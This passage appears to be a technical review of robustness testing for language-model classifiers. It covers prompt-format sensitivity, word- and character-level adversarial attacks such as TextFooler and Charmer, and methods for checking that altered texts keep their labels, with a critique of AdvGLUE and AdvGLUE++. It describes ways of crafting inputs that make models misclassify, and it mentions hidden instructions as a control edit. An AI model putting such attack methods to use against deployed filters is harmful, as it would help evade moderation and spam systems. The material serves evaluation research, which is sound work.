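| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
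| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models were about as sensitive to word-level changes as the open-weight ones. In the worst cases, Claude lost 6.5 points to runs of extra spaces and GPT-5 lost 9.3 points to typos, but averaged over all six word-level perturbations, Claude lost 3.2 points and GPT-5 lost 5.5. The typo setting is also harsher than most real typing, since it gives each word a 50% chance of being altered.

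These results don't establish that Claude is more robust than GPT-5. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% intervals overlapped, at 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. Its clean accuracy was only 74.0%, compared with 81.5% for Qwen3-32B, so the test didn't measure its best performance.

Padding the text with five quotation marks at each end, which adds no information, lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points, and by 27.3 points when the prompt included solved examples. Added line breaks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 3.3 points without examples and 20.3 points with them. For Llama 3.3 70B, however, examples reduced the loss from quotation marks. These results are less favorable to solved examples than those in PromptRobust. The difference may arise because examples can make up for a damaged instruction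 by also showing the model what to do, but can't repair a damaged question.

A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting any change of order, even a swap between two nearly equal models. When the prompt contained no solved examples, the rank correlation with the original order (where 1 means identical) was 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 after padding with line breaks. Each model answered each version of a question only once, so some of the reordering may be ordinary variation between runs.

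Reasoning step by step before answering, known as chain-of-thought, made little difference to robustness. Romanou and colleagues tested it on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted common words and extra spaces. Accuracy fell 2.8 points without chain-of-thought (from 92.0% to 89.2%) and 2.4 points with it (from 93.0% to 90.6%). Both losses are smaller than Claude's 6.5 points in the table, partly because this analysis pooled all the questions instead of weighting the six benchmarks equally. It also left out questions where the scoring program couldn't find an answer. A model that graded the quality of the reasoning scored it two to three points out of 100 lower when the questions were perturbed, which may be why reasoning gave so little protection.

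The researchers also report a brittleness score, based on how often the same question switches between right and wrong as its wording changes.

### Format changes on classification tasks

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models*, from May 2026, is closer to ordinary classification. Its nine tasks include detecting threats in online comments, sorting sentences by type of stereotype and choosing the right ending for a story. Its format perturbations change only the structure of the prompt, such as replacing "Sentence 1:" and "Option 1:" with "Sentence [I]-" and "Option i." Its text perturbations add invisible characters, markup or keyboard typos.

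The table shows the average loss as a share of clean balanced accuracy, which gives each label equal weight however common it is.

| Model | Format perturbations | Text perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2% | 21.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.9% | 2.8% |

These averages cover only tasks that the researchers selected because performance fell. On a longer list of 24 tasks, the paper reports a mean loss of 6.4 points for Llama, compared with 22.9 on the six selected tasks. The median change was a loss of about 2.6 points, and changing the format improved accuracy on eight of the 24. All three models are base models, without the further training that teaches a chat model to follow instructions, so they may be more sensitive to such changes than the models most people use.

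The study's main contribution is an explanation for part of the loss. Let $M_i(x)$ be the model's score for label $i$ before softmax. The average effect of random perturbations on that score is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[M_i(x+\delta) - M_i(x)\right]$$

If perturbations only scattered the scores, this average would be zero. The researchers found that it was not zero for many of a model's internal features, so perturbations can push the model consistently in one direction. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis similarly found that deleting nouns made a model favour one answer word.

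If a new instruction or format shifts a model's scores consistently, we can estimate the shift and subtract it. The corrected score is $M_i^*(x) = M_i(x) - b_i(x)$, where $b_i(x)$ is the predicted shift. Suppose a model gives "threat" a score of 2.0 and "no threat" 1.5, and a new format typically adds 0.8 to "no threat". The wrong label now scores higher, 2.3 to 2.0, and subtracting 0.8 restores the right one. Estimating the shift requires clean and perturbed versions of some texts, but not their correct labels.

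On average, this correction recovered 93% of the accuracy lost to format changes for Qwen and 68% for Olmo, while lowering clean accuracy by 3% to 4%. For Llama it recovered only 20%, mainly because it made performance on one task much worse. It also worked less well against text perturbations, where it lowered Llama's clean accuracy by 16%. A developer who expects mostly clean input could easily lose more accuracy than they gain.

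### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues, which found that changes to spacing, separators and capital letters could shift accuracy by up to 76 points on some models. It also cites later work in which more capable models were less sensitive to format, though still affected by it.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 different templates. When a program scored the answers by comparing the probabilities of the options, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read Gemma's written replies and judged whether they matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point. This change in scoring also raised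 the average correlation between model rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

That is strong evidence that rigid scoring can exaggerate sensitivity, but the template can still change individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people check answers to a sample of questions from six benchmarks. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. Average accuracy can stay steady despite these changes because the gains and losses cancel out.

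Some of the worst results in the other studies also look like scoring failures. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% in Brittlebench with solved examples and added quotation marks, about half what random guessing would score on questions with four or five options. When Zhu and colleagues combined their BERT-Attack instructions with the perturbed film-review sentences in AdvGLUE, GPT-4 scored 0%, compared with 63.5% on the same sentences with clean instructions. Random guessing would have scored higher, so GPT-4 had probably stopped giving either label.

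Vague prompts make this more likely. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared minimal prompts, which don't describe the task or list the labels, with prompts that do both. They tried ten versions of each. These are the results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on SST-2, with the standard deviation across the ten versions in brackets:

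| How the label was read | Minimal prompts | Prompts with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Higher probability of the two label words | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
| Label found in the written reply | 4.1% (3.6) | 72.7% (21.3) |

With a minimal prompt, the model often carried on writing about the film. Its internal activations were much the same with either kind of prompt, and the problems appeared mainly in the last layers, so the model may have recognised the sentiment without stating it. Using the instruction-tuned version of Llama and adding two solved examples per label raised accuracy with minimal prompts to 95.1%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4. But on AG News, a news-sorting task, instructions lowered the base models' accuracy when Pecher and colleagues compared label probabilities.

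A tester should name the allowed labels in the prompt and count unreadable replies separately from wrong labels. An unreadable reply is still a failure if the company's own software can't read it. To isolate the effect of the instruction, *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) changes only the opening line of the prompt and keeps the rest, including the request to return one word, "positive or negative". *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes that the choice and order of solved examples can also change predictions, so any examples should stay fixed too.

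### Whether to call a format change adversarial

An adversarial example is one that somebody chose because the model gets it wrong. The instructions in PromptRobust are adversarial in this sense, because a search selected them for how much they reduced the model's performance. Zhu and colleagues still acknowledge "a slight abuse of terminology", since they use the same name for an attacker's deliberate edits and an ordinary user's mistakes. The random changes in *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* are not adversarial, as the paper states.

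Brittlebench falls in between. Nobody searched for its perturbations, but its main table reports only the worst result in each group. Selecting that result is itself a small search, and its outcome depends on how many perturbations the tester tries.

The word "adversarial" suggests a threat that is often absent when only the instruction or format changes. In most classification systems the developer writes the instruction and can try several versions and keep the best one. A stranger who submits a review can't add a typo to it. The developer has no such control over the reviews, so a model that fails on misspelled reviews is a bigger problem than one that fails on a misspelled instruction. The distinction matters less in a chat window, where the user writes both the instruction and the text to be classified. There is still a case for using the word broadly, because a label caused by a stray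 quotation mark is just as wrong if the mark was an accident, and anyone who wanted to fool the model could add one deliberately.

Format sensitivity also makes comparisons between models less reliable, even without an attacker or a careless user. If switching between equally reasonable instructions changes a model's accuracy by five points, a three-point lead over another model on one instruction is weak evidence that the first model is better.

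It is clearer to keep "adversarial" for changes that someone selected because they cause errors, and to call the rest prompt or format sensitivity. In both cases, testers should report how many versions they tried and whether the score is the average or the worst across them.

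## Checking that the label still holds

These tests go wrong mainly when a perturbation changes the correct answer and the tester records the model's correct label as a failure.

Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, collected about 1.5 million altered texts that had changed a classifier's answer. One of the originals is the short film review "the acting is amateurish", which a model labelled negative. These are two of the edits that changed its label:

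| Edited review | Model's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| the acting is amateirish | positive (82.1% confidence) | negative |
| the acting is enthusiastic | positive (62.3% confidence) | positive |

Both edits counted as successful attacks, but only the first exposed a real error, since people can easily understand the sentence despite the typo. The second edit turned the sentence into praise, so "positive" is the right label.

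Invalid edits can also make a model look better than it is. If the model had still called "the acting is enthusiastic" negative, the tester would have counted the wrong answer as robust.

The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* already warned that edits must not change the correct output for a text, and noted that few of the attacks it covered took this into account.

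### What people made of the altered texts

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms: TextFooler, run against BERT, and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, run against a recurrent network. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and showed each one beside its original to ten paid workers. The workers rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning.

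The researchers wanted an average of at least 4, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. The researchers also report that 38% of the perturbations introduced grammatical errors, based on an automatic grammar checker rather than the human judges.

They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It used the same search but required a word similarity of at least 0.9 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and it used the grammar checker to reject edits. They chose the two thresholds using human ratings.

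| Dataset | Meaning rating, original attack | Meaning rating, strict attack | Success rate, original attack | Success rate, strict attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the word-similarity rule. Without that rule, the strict attack succeeded 53% to 87% of the time. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two points.

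The strict rules also blocked some valid edits, so this doesn't mean that more than 70% of TextFooler's examples had the wrong label. Morris and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen attempts on film reviews. TextFooler succeeded on nine and the strict version on one. Some of the lost examples were clearly bad, such as "beautifully articulated portrayals" becoming "terribly jointed portrayals". But another changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which hardly affects the reviewer's opinion.

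The strict rules are meant to preserve meaning, but a classification test needs only the label to stay the same. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured both. They recruited 378 people to read original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. The readers gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts.

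For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly different from the originals, although readers gave it only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving the meaning. The lowest figure was 55.4%, close to chance, for both BAE and CLARE, which get their replacement words from a language model.

The correct label can also change when the meaning doesn't. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the label.

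Estimates of how often an attack changes a text so much that its original label no longer holds vary widely, partly because researchers ask different questions. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed failed to preserve meaning. Asthana and colleagues asked five workers to rate the sentiment or toxicity of each text from 1 to 5, and found that the original label still held for about 51% of the sentiment examples and 81% of the abuse examples. They counted a neutral median rating as a lost label, so the other 49% of sentiment examples include texts whose sentiment had merely become unclear.

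### Why the replacements are often not synonyms

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022), Chiang and Lee traced the problem to the lists that attacks choose words from. A thesaurus such as WordNet groups synonyms by sense, but attacks usually pool all the senses of a word. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means "express a good opinion of", and "commend" is a synonym. WordNet also offers "urge", which belongs to a different sense and doesn't fit the review.

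Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 word replacements that PWWS, an attack that uses WordNet, made when attacking a news topic classifier. Only 20.2% were synonyms for the original word in the sense used in the text. Another 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the word, and most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

Word embeddings, which TextFooler uses to find substitutes, gave even fewer synonyms, and so did BERT. The table shows the average make-up of the first 30 candidates for a word.

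| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Other form of the word | Antonym | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embedding | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

Few words have 30 or 50 synonyms, so an attack that uses a list of that many candidates will get mostly words that aren't synonyms. A shorter list would contain fewer bad candidates but would also lower the attack's success rate, so researchers have little incentive to use one.

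These figures help explain why meaning drifts, but they don't show how many labels change. Chiang and Lee used a program to identify each word's sense and didn't ask people to judge the words in the last column. Their task also made label changes less likely, since replacing "recommend" with "urge" is unlikely to turn a business story into a sports story.

### Four checks, from cheapest to most expensive

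**Limiting the number of changed words** takes almost no effort, but a single changed word can still reverse the label, as "enthusiastic" did. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of words changed and whether readers gave the correct label. Texts with more changes were less clear and looked more suspicious, so a limit still helps keep them readable.

Scoring the similarity between the original and altered texts requires only another small model. Chiang and Lee tested the sentence encoder used by TextFooler by replacing up to ten words per news text with synonyms, antonyms or random words. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. Even with random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while attacks often set the minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower.

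Comparing individual words in TextFooler's embedding works better for antonyms, but it was poor at separating right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones. It scored 0.63 on a scale where the researchers put guessing at 0.5 and a perfect score at 1.

Automatic grammar checkers also miss errors. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form, and the checker found only 0.97 errors per sentence. Morris and colleagues used the same checker both to filter their strict attack and to measure its errors, so their result of zero errors means only that the checker found none.

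A search also makes any weakness in a filter more serious. Reversing a review's meaning is an easy way to change a model's label, so if the filter lets a few such edits through, an attack that tries hundreds is likely to find one. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacks the similarity models themselves to measure how easily they accept a bad edit.

**A language-model judge** can decide whether the original and edited texts mean the same, or it can label the edited text without seeing the original label. The second method is closer to what a classification test needs. But the judge also makes mistakes. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge's hate-speech labels matched human labels on 86.4% of one set of texts and 87.6% of another. If 5% of a test's labels are wrong, a judge that errs on 13% of texts will flag more correct labels than wrong ones.

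An edit that fools the model under test may also fool the judge. The tester would then discard a valid adversarial example, and the model would look more robust than it is.

Using several human annotators is the most reliable check and the most expensive. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per rating, so ten ratings for each of 1,000 examples would cost $600. One rating isn't enough because people disagree. On average, only about five of the ten workers who rated an example chose its most common rating.

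The tester therefore needs an agreement threshold, such as four of five annotators giving the original label. A strict threshold discards some valid examples that are hard to read, and a loose one keeps some whose correct label has changed. Filtering for AdvGLUE removed about 90% of the candidate examples.

Morris and colleagues warn against asking how "similar" two texts are, because people tend to call texts similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. For a classification test, it's better to show people the edited text alone and ask for its label.

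Annotators should also label some unedited texts, so that the tester can estimate how often they are wrong anyway. The share of edited texts that kept their label is then:

$$v = \frac{p-b}{a-b}$$

- $v$ is the share of edited texts whose original label still holds.
- $p$ is the share of edited texts to which annotators gave the original label.
- $a$ is how often annotators give the original label when it still holds, estimated from unedited texts.
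- $b$ is how often they give the original label when it no longer holds.

In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, $p$ was 0.719 and $a$ was 0.888. If the invalid edits reversed the sentiment and readers were equally accurate on those texts, $b$ would be 0.112 and $v$ about 78%. If the invalid edits only made the sentiment unclear and readers guessed, $b$ would be 0.5 and $v$ about 56%. The raw figure of 71.9% could therefore be too low or too high.

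### Why a judge needs a control

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool that applies to a text any of 68 perturbations from 11 families. Tran asked Llama-3.3-70B, a language model, whether the original and edited texts in each of 313 pairs had the same meaning.

| Edits | Examples | Share judged to have the same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | doubled spaces, tabs, line breaks | 1.00 |
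| Normalization | curly quotation marks, expanded abbreviations | 1.00 |
| Padding | quotation marks or spaces at each end | 1.00 |
| Word-level | typos, synonyms, split words | 0.74 |
| Average of all edits intended to preserve meaning | | 0.67 |
| Control: edits intended to change the content | hidden instructions | 0.15 |

The control makes the perfect score for formatting more credible, because it shows that the judge was not accepting everything. The judge rejected most of the edits it should have rejected.

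Tran also measured how much of the text had changed, since a judge might approve a pair just because the two texts are nearly identical. This measure correlated only modestly with the judge's verdicts (−0.37), so it gave separate information. The similarity of the texts' embeddings correlated more strongly with them (0.57), which made it less useful as a second check.

The exact rates are uncertain because all the pairs came from only six source texts. The judge also made errors in both directions. It often rejected character edits, such as look-alike letters, that Tran says a person would still understand. But it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which looks like a different question.

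Hidden instructions are also an easy control. For a test of word replacements in reviews, a better control would be a set of single-word edits known to reverse the sentiment, because the judge needs to catch edits like these.

*S1-Evo* (2026) adds misleading text to the inputs of decision models. Three language-model judges checked 400 attacked examples and found that, on average, the correct answer was unchanged in 96.75% of them. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence if the same judges often miss edits that do change the answer.

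### How many successes remain after checking

*DecisionRobust* checked labels by having GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer about 10,000 items that had been edited to fool Jev. Neither model was given the reference answers, and an attack passed the check only if both models' answers matched the reference.

The check lowered the attack success rate on Jev from 69.7% to 36.6%. On the other five models, the rate ranged from 38.9% to 51.9% without the check and from 12.5% to 22.5% with it. The check removed 42% to 74% of the apparent successes, depending on the model.

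The losses also varied by type of edit. These are the results for Jev on SST-2. The Charmer attack searches for character insertions, deletions and substitutions.

| Attack | Edits | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | characters | 22.4% | 18.4% |
| Charmer | characters | 94.9% | 59.2% |
| TextFooler | words | 30.6% | 12.2% |
| SememePSO | words | 64.3% | 13.3% |
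| Syntactic paraphrasing | sentences | 12.2% | 1.0% |

Without the check, SememePSO appears almost three times as effective as DeepWordBug, but DeepWordBug is ahead once the check is applied. One of the valid character edits changed "this was god awful" to "this was god aiful", which led Jev and three of the other five models to label a hostile review positive.

An example can fail the check even if the edit leaves the correct label unchanged, because the two judges may be unable to answer the original item. In a market price forecasting task, the check cut the success rate on Jev from 85.9% to 19.7%, but a language model could easily get such a forecast wrong without any edit. Testers can reduce this problem by giving the judges the original items first and setting aside those they get wrong.

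For the final set, the researchers also had GPT-5 compare the original and edited texts, and a person made the final decision on every perturbed text. This is practical for a small test set. A tester with less money could check a random sample of the typos and format changes and use most of the annotators' time on word replacements and paraphrases, which are more likely to change the label.

### Attackers who don't need natural text

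Some researchers think the field places too much emphasis on making edits look natural. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that security research should start from real attackers' goals, which may not require edits that go unnoticed.

*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) argues that careful synonym attacks are unrealistic in spam and on social media because they require knowledge of the model or free access to its predictions, whereas a crude misspelling only has to be readable. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) extracted more than 600,000 altered spellings from text that people had written. An attack using these spellings succeeded about 83% of the time against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa.

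This is a good argument for dropping the requirements of correct grammar and natural wording when testing a spam filter or a moderation system. Testers still need to check the label, because if an altered insult no longer reads as an insult, the filter is right to let it through.

Some attackers need natural text. A phishing email has to convince its reader, and awkward wording may raise suspicion. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers thought 60.3% of altered reviews had been changed by a computer, compared with 21.4% of originals.

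Tests meant to represent ordinary users also need a check that people would plausibly write the altered text. TextFooler fooled BERT by changing a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens". The change keeps the original label, but hardly anyone would write that phrase by accident.

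## Using a fixed test set: AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++

Running attacks and checking the labels takes time and money, so many testers use altered texts that other researchers have already made. The best-known collection is AdvGLUE. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks and paid people to check many of the results. In 2023 a team that included several of them added AdvGLUE++, a much larger set aimed at newer models. A low score on AdvGLUE is better evidence of a weakness than a low score on AdvGLUE++, mainly because the two teams handled the labels differently.

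### Building AdvGLUE

The five tasks are SST-2, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE. The researchers left out GLUE's grammar task because it had no well-defined automatic attacks. They altered items from GLUE's public development sets, using all of SST-2 and RTE and a sample of 1,000 items from each larger set.

| Type of change | Methods | Did AdvGLUE's annotators check the labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Words and characters | TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-Attack, SememePSO, CompAttack | Yes |
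| Rewritten sentences | Syntactic paraphrase, T3, AdvFever | Yes |
| Added distractions | StressTest's true statements, CheckList's links and user names | No |
| Written by people or from their templates | CheckList, StressTest, ANLI, AdvSQuAD | No |

Three of these methods are new here. CompAttack uses gradients to combine the other word-level edits. T3 shifts a neural network's internal summary of a sentence and generates a new sentence from the shifted summary. AdvFever applies 23 rewriting rules.

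The examples in the first two rows went through four steps:

1. The researchers ran each attack against three surrogate models trained on GLUE: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.
2. They kept an example only if it also fooled the two surrogates it wasn't made for.
3. They dropped word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. For rewritten sentences, they kept those that an automatic measure scored as most similar to the original.
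4. Five people labelled each remaining example. It stayed in the set if at least four of them agreed and their label matched the original one.

To qualify, an annotator had to correctly label at least 85% of a batch of 20 ordinary items. Of the 100 people who tried each task, 70 qualified for SST-2 but only 33 for MNLI.

### What the filter removed

TextFooler succeeded on 95.4% of the SST-2 sentences that the surrogates had originally classified correctly. After filtering, the rate was 9.0%. This is what happened to every 100 successful examples:

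| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to fool the other surrogates | 63.6 | 36.4 |
| Changed more than 15% of the words | 11.1 | 25.4 |
| Fewer than four annotators agreed | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| Annotators agreed on a different label | 5.4 | 9.4 |

The paper's abstract says that around 90% of the examples changed the original meaning or misled the annotators. But annotators rejected only 16% of the TextFooler examples, and most of the others never reached them. Across the five tasks, annotators removed an average of 10% to 14% of word-level examples. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), a study of Tibetan, still repeats the 90% figure as a measure of how often attacks produce invalid or ambiguous text.

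The annotators rejected 63% of the TextFooler examples they saw. That rate may not apply to the examples they didn't see, because the transfer step tends to keep bad edits. If an edit turns praise into criticism, every good classifier should change its label, so the edit counts as fooling all three surrogates.

The four-out-of-five rule also removes some good items. Individual annotators labelled 89.2% of ordinary SST-2 sentences and 80.4% of ordinary MNLI items correctly. If their mistakes were independent, about 9% of the SST-2 sentences and 25% of the MNLI items would fail the rule.

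Typos passed human review much more often than word replacements. On SST-2, only about 13 of every 100 examples from TextBugger, which introduces typos, reached the annotators, but 10 of those 13 passed. For TextFooler, which replaces words, 9 out of 25 passed.

### The final set

AdvGLUE's test set has 4,978 items:

| Task | Word-level | Sentence-level | Human-written | Total | Not checked by AdvGLUE's annotators |
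|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 731 | 531 | 158 | 1,420 | 478 |
| QQP | 320 | 37 | 65 | 422 | 65 |
| MNLI | 874 | 603 | 387 | 1,864 | 773 |
| QNLI | 453 | 378 | 137 | 968 | 356 |
| RTE | 168 | 136 | 0 | 304 | 88 |
| All | 2,546 | 1,685 | 747 | 4,978 | 1,760 |

The items in the last column make up 35% of the set. Wang and colleagues considered them valid by definition or because earlier researchers had checked them. Some of the labels on these items are probably still wrong, since annotators in the original StressTest study didn't always agree with the labels after similar additions.

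Annotators can also miss mistakes. One QQP item originally paired a question about learning MMA (mixed martial arts) at 26 with one about learning it at 24. An attack rewrote the first as "You can learn MMA at 24?", so both questions are now about the same age. The paper gives this as an example of a model wrongly answering "equivalent", but that answer looks right.

The paper also reports a "human accuracy" of 87% for SST-2. This is how often one randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority, but the researchers had kept only items on which at least four of the five annotators agreed. The figure is not a useful baseline for models because this filtering made it unlikely to fall much below 80%.

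Human-written items need separate treatment because they have no unaltered version in GLUE. DeBERTa, the best model in 2021, got 74.9% of the typo items right but only 22.8% of the ANLI items. ANLI's questions are hard even without perturbation, so the 22.8% doesn't measure how much an edit lowered the model's accuracy.

### The 2021 scores and the choice of surrogates

These are average scores, in per cent, for the large version of each model:

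| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 52.1 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 51.5 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 33.6 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 32.7 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 31.8 |

Training methods meant to make models more robust didn't help much. Three such methods changed RoBERTa's AdvGLUE score by between −4.2 and +3.5 points.

The score drops in the table don't estimate how often an attack would succeed against these models. GLUE scores come from ordinary items, while most of AdvGLUE consists of the small share of altered items that fooled all three surrogate models, so it is hard for BERT and RoBERTa by construction.

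Keeping only the altered texts that one model misclassified can make equally robust models look different. Suppose models A and B each misclassify 100 of 1,000 altered texts, including 40 that both misclassify. If a tester keeps only the 100 that A misclassified, A scores 0% and B scores 60%.

BERT scored above zero on AdvGLUE because the researchers tested a new copy, trained with a different random seed from the surrogate. The new copy classified 42% of the TextFooler items correctly, although the surrogate had misclassified all of them. Some of the surrogate's failures were therefore specific to its training run.

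Wang and colleagues discuss the objection that a model could top the leaderboard just by making different mistakes from the surrogates. They reply that the examples transfer to other models, and point out that ELECTRA, which wasn't a surrogate, scored lower than RoBERTa. This is good evidence that the examples are hard for more than two families of model, but weaker evidence that the ranking is fair, because ELECTRA did worse than RoBERTa only on MNLI and RTE, and did as well or better on SST-2, QNLI and QQP.

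The same problem appeared in ANLI, where BERT outscored RoBERTa on examples people wrote to fool RoBERTa. A tester can reasonably use AdvGLUE to compare two models unrelated to the surrogates, but a comparison between RoBERTa and T5 favours T5 because RoBERTa was one of the surrogates.

### AdvGLUE++

By 2023, people were prompting chat models to classify text, but the models attacked to make AdvGLUE were much older and smaller. In section 5 of DecodingTrust, Wang and colleagues made AdvGLUE++ by attacking three open-weight chat models: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. They used TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-Attack, SememePSO and SemAttack, which uses gradients to choose replacement words close to the originals in the model's own embedding space. All five change only words or characters, so AdvGLUE++ has no paraphrases, added sentences or human-written items.

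A chat model has no separate output for each label, so the researchers searched for edits that changed the model's probabilities, after the prompt, for the candidate answers, such as "positive" and "negative".

This produced 42,017 items, which the researchers gave to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows average accuracy in per cent with the simplest of their three prompts.

| Test items | Number | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
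|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered GLUE items | not stated | 79.1 | 87.6 |
| AdvGLUE | 738 | 67.4 | 78.2 |
| AdvGLUE++, made against StableVicuna | 18,409 | 59.7 | 63.3 |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Vicuna | 12,124 | 50.4 | 59.0 |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Alpaca | 11,484 | 49.2 | 55.6 |

DecodingTrust describes its AdvGLUE items as the test set, but its cost breakdown lists 738 prompts, which is the size of the public development set according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. When the paper compares GPT-4 with the best model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard (65.8%), the two scores therefore probably come from different items. The development set has only 78 QQP pairs, so one answer changes the accuracy on that task by 1.3 points.

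Warning the models about altered text made little difference. With a prompt that mentioned typos and synonym substitutions and asked the model to ignore them, GPT-4 scored 78.4% on AdvGLUE and GPT-3.5 scored 64.1%. When GPT-4 did not give one of the permitted answers, it often called a review neutral. This counts as an error on SST-2, though it may be a fair description if an edit has made the sentence's opinion unclear.

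The large number of items in AdvGLUE++ is also somewhat misleading. The 7,734 QNLI items made against StableVicuna came from 1,000 original pairs, an average of nearly eight versions per pair. Some results for individual attacks also seem to be based on very few examples. DecodingTrust highlights a 100% success rate for BERT-Attack against GPT-3.5, using examples made against Vicuna for one half of MNLI. The success rates for TextBugger, TextFooler and SememePSO on the same task match fractions with denominators of 13, 17 and 11, so the 100% may also come from a handful of texts.

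### Labels that nobody checked

For AdvGLUE++, DecodingTrust does not mention any annotators, agreement threshold or test of whether the original labels still held. It says its five attacks preserve the meaning of the sentences, but AdvGLUE's annotators had rejected many examples from four of those attacks. DecodingTrust also describes no transfer step, so an example only had to fool the model it was made against.

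If 30% of the labels in AdvGLUE++ were wrong, a model that classified every text correctly would score only 70%. A model could score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels, perhaps because it had memorised the answers to the original GLUE items.

The results for individual tasks suggest that this is a serious problem. These are GPT-4's scores, with MNLI limited to the half that uses the same kinds of text as its training data:

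| Test items | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 69.9 | 92.2 | 70.0 | 80.2 | 88.8 |
| AdvGLUE++, Alpaca | 77.2 | 23.1 | 65.7 | 57.5 | 48.6 |
| AdvGLUE++, Vicuna | 84.6 | 68.8 | 47.4 | 76.4 | 45.3 |
| AdvGLUE++, StableVicuna | 78.6 | 51.0 | 71.4 | 65.4 | 51.8 |

GPT-4 scored higher on AdvGLUE++ than on AdvGLUE for film reviews, but its average across all tasks was lower. The drop comes from the tasks that compare two texts, where changing one word can easily change the right answer.

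The strangest result is the 23.1% accuracy on the QQP pairs made against Alpaca, where guessing would get about 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 24.6% on the same pairs. Since there are only two labels, both models must have given the same answer, opposite to the recorded label, on at least about half of the pairs.

Wrong labels would explain that, but a weakness that Alpaca shares with OpenAI's models might explain it too. Alpaca's developers trained it on answers from GPT-3.5, so an edit that fools Alpaca may be unusually likely to fool OpenAI's models. Someone would have to relabel the pairs to find out how much each explanation contributes.

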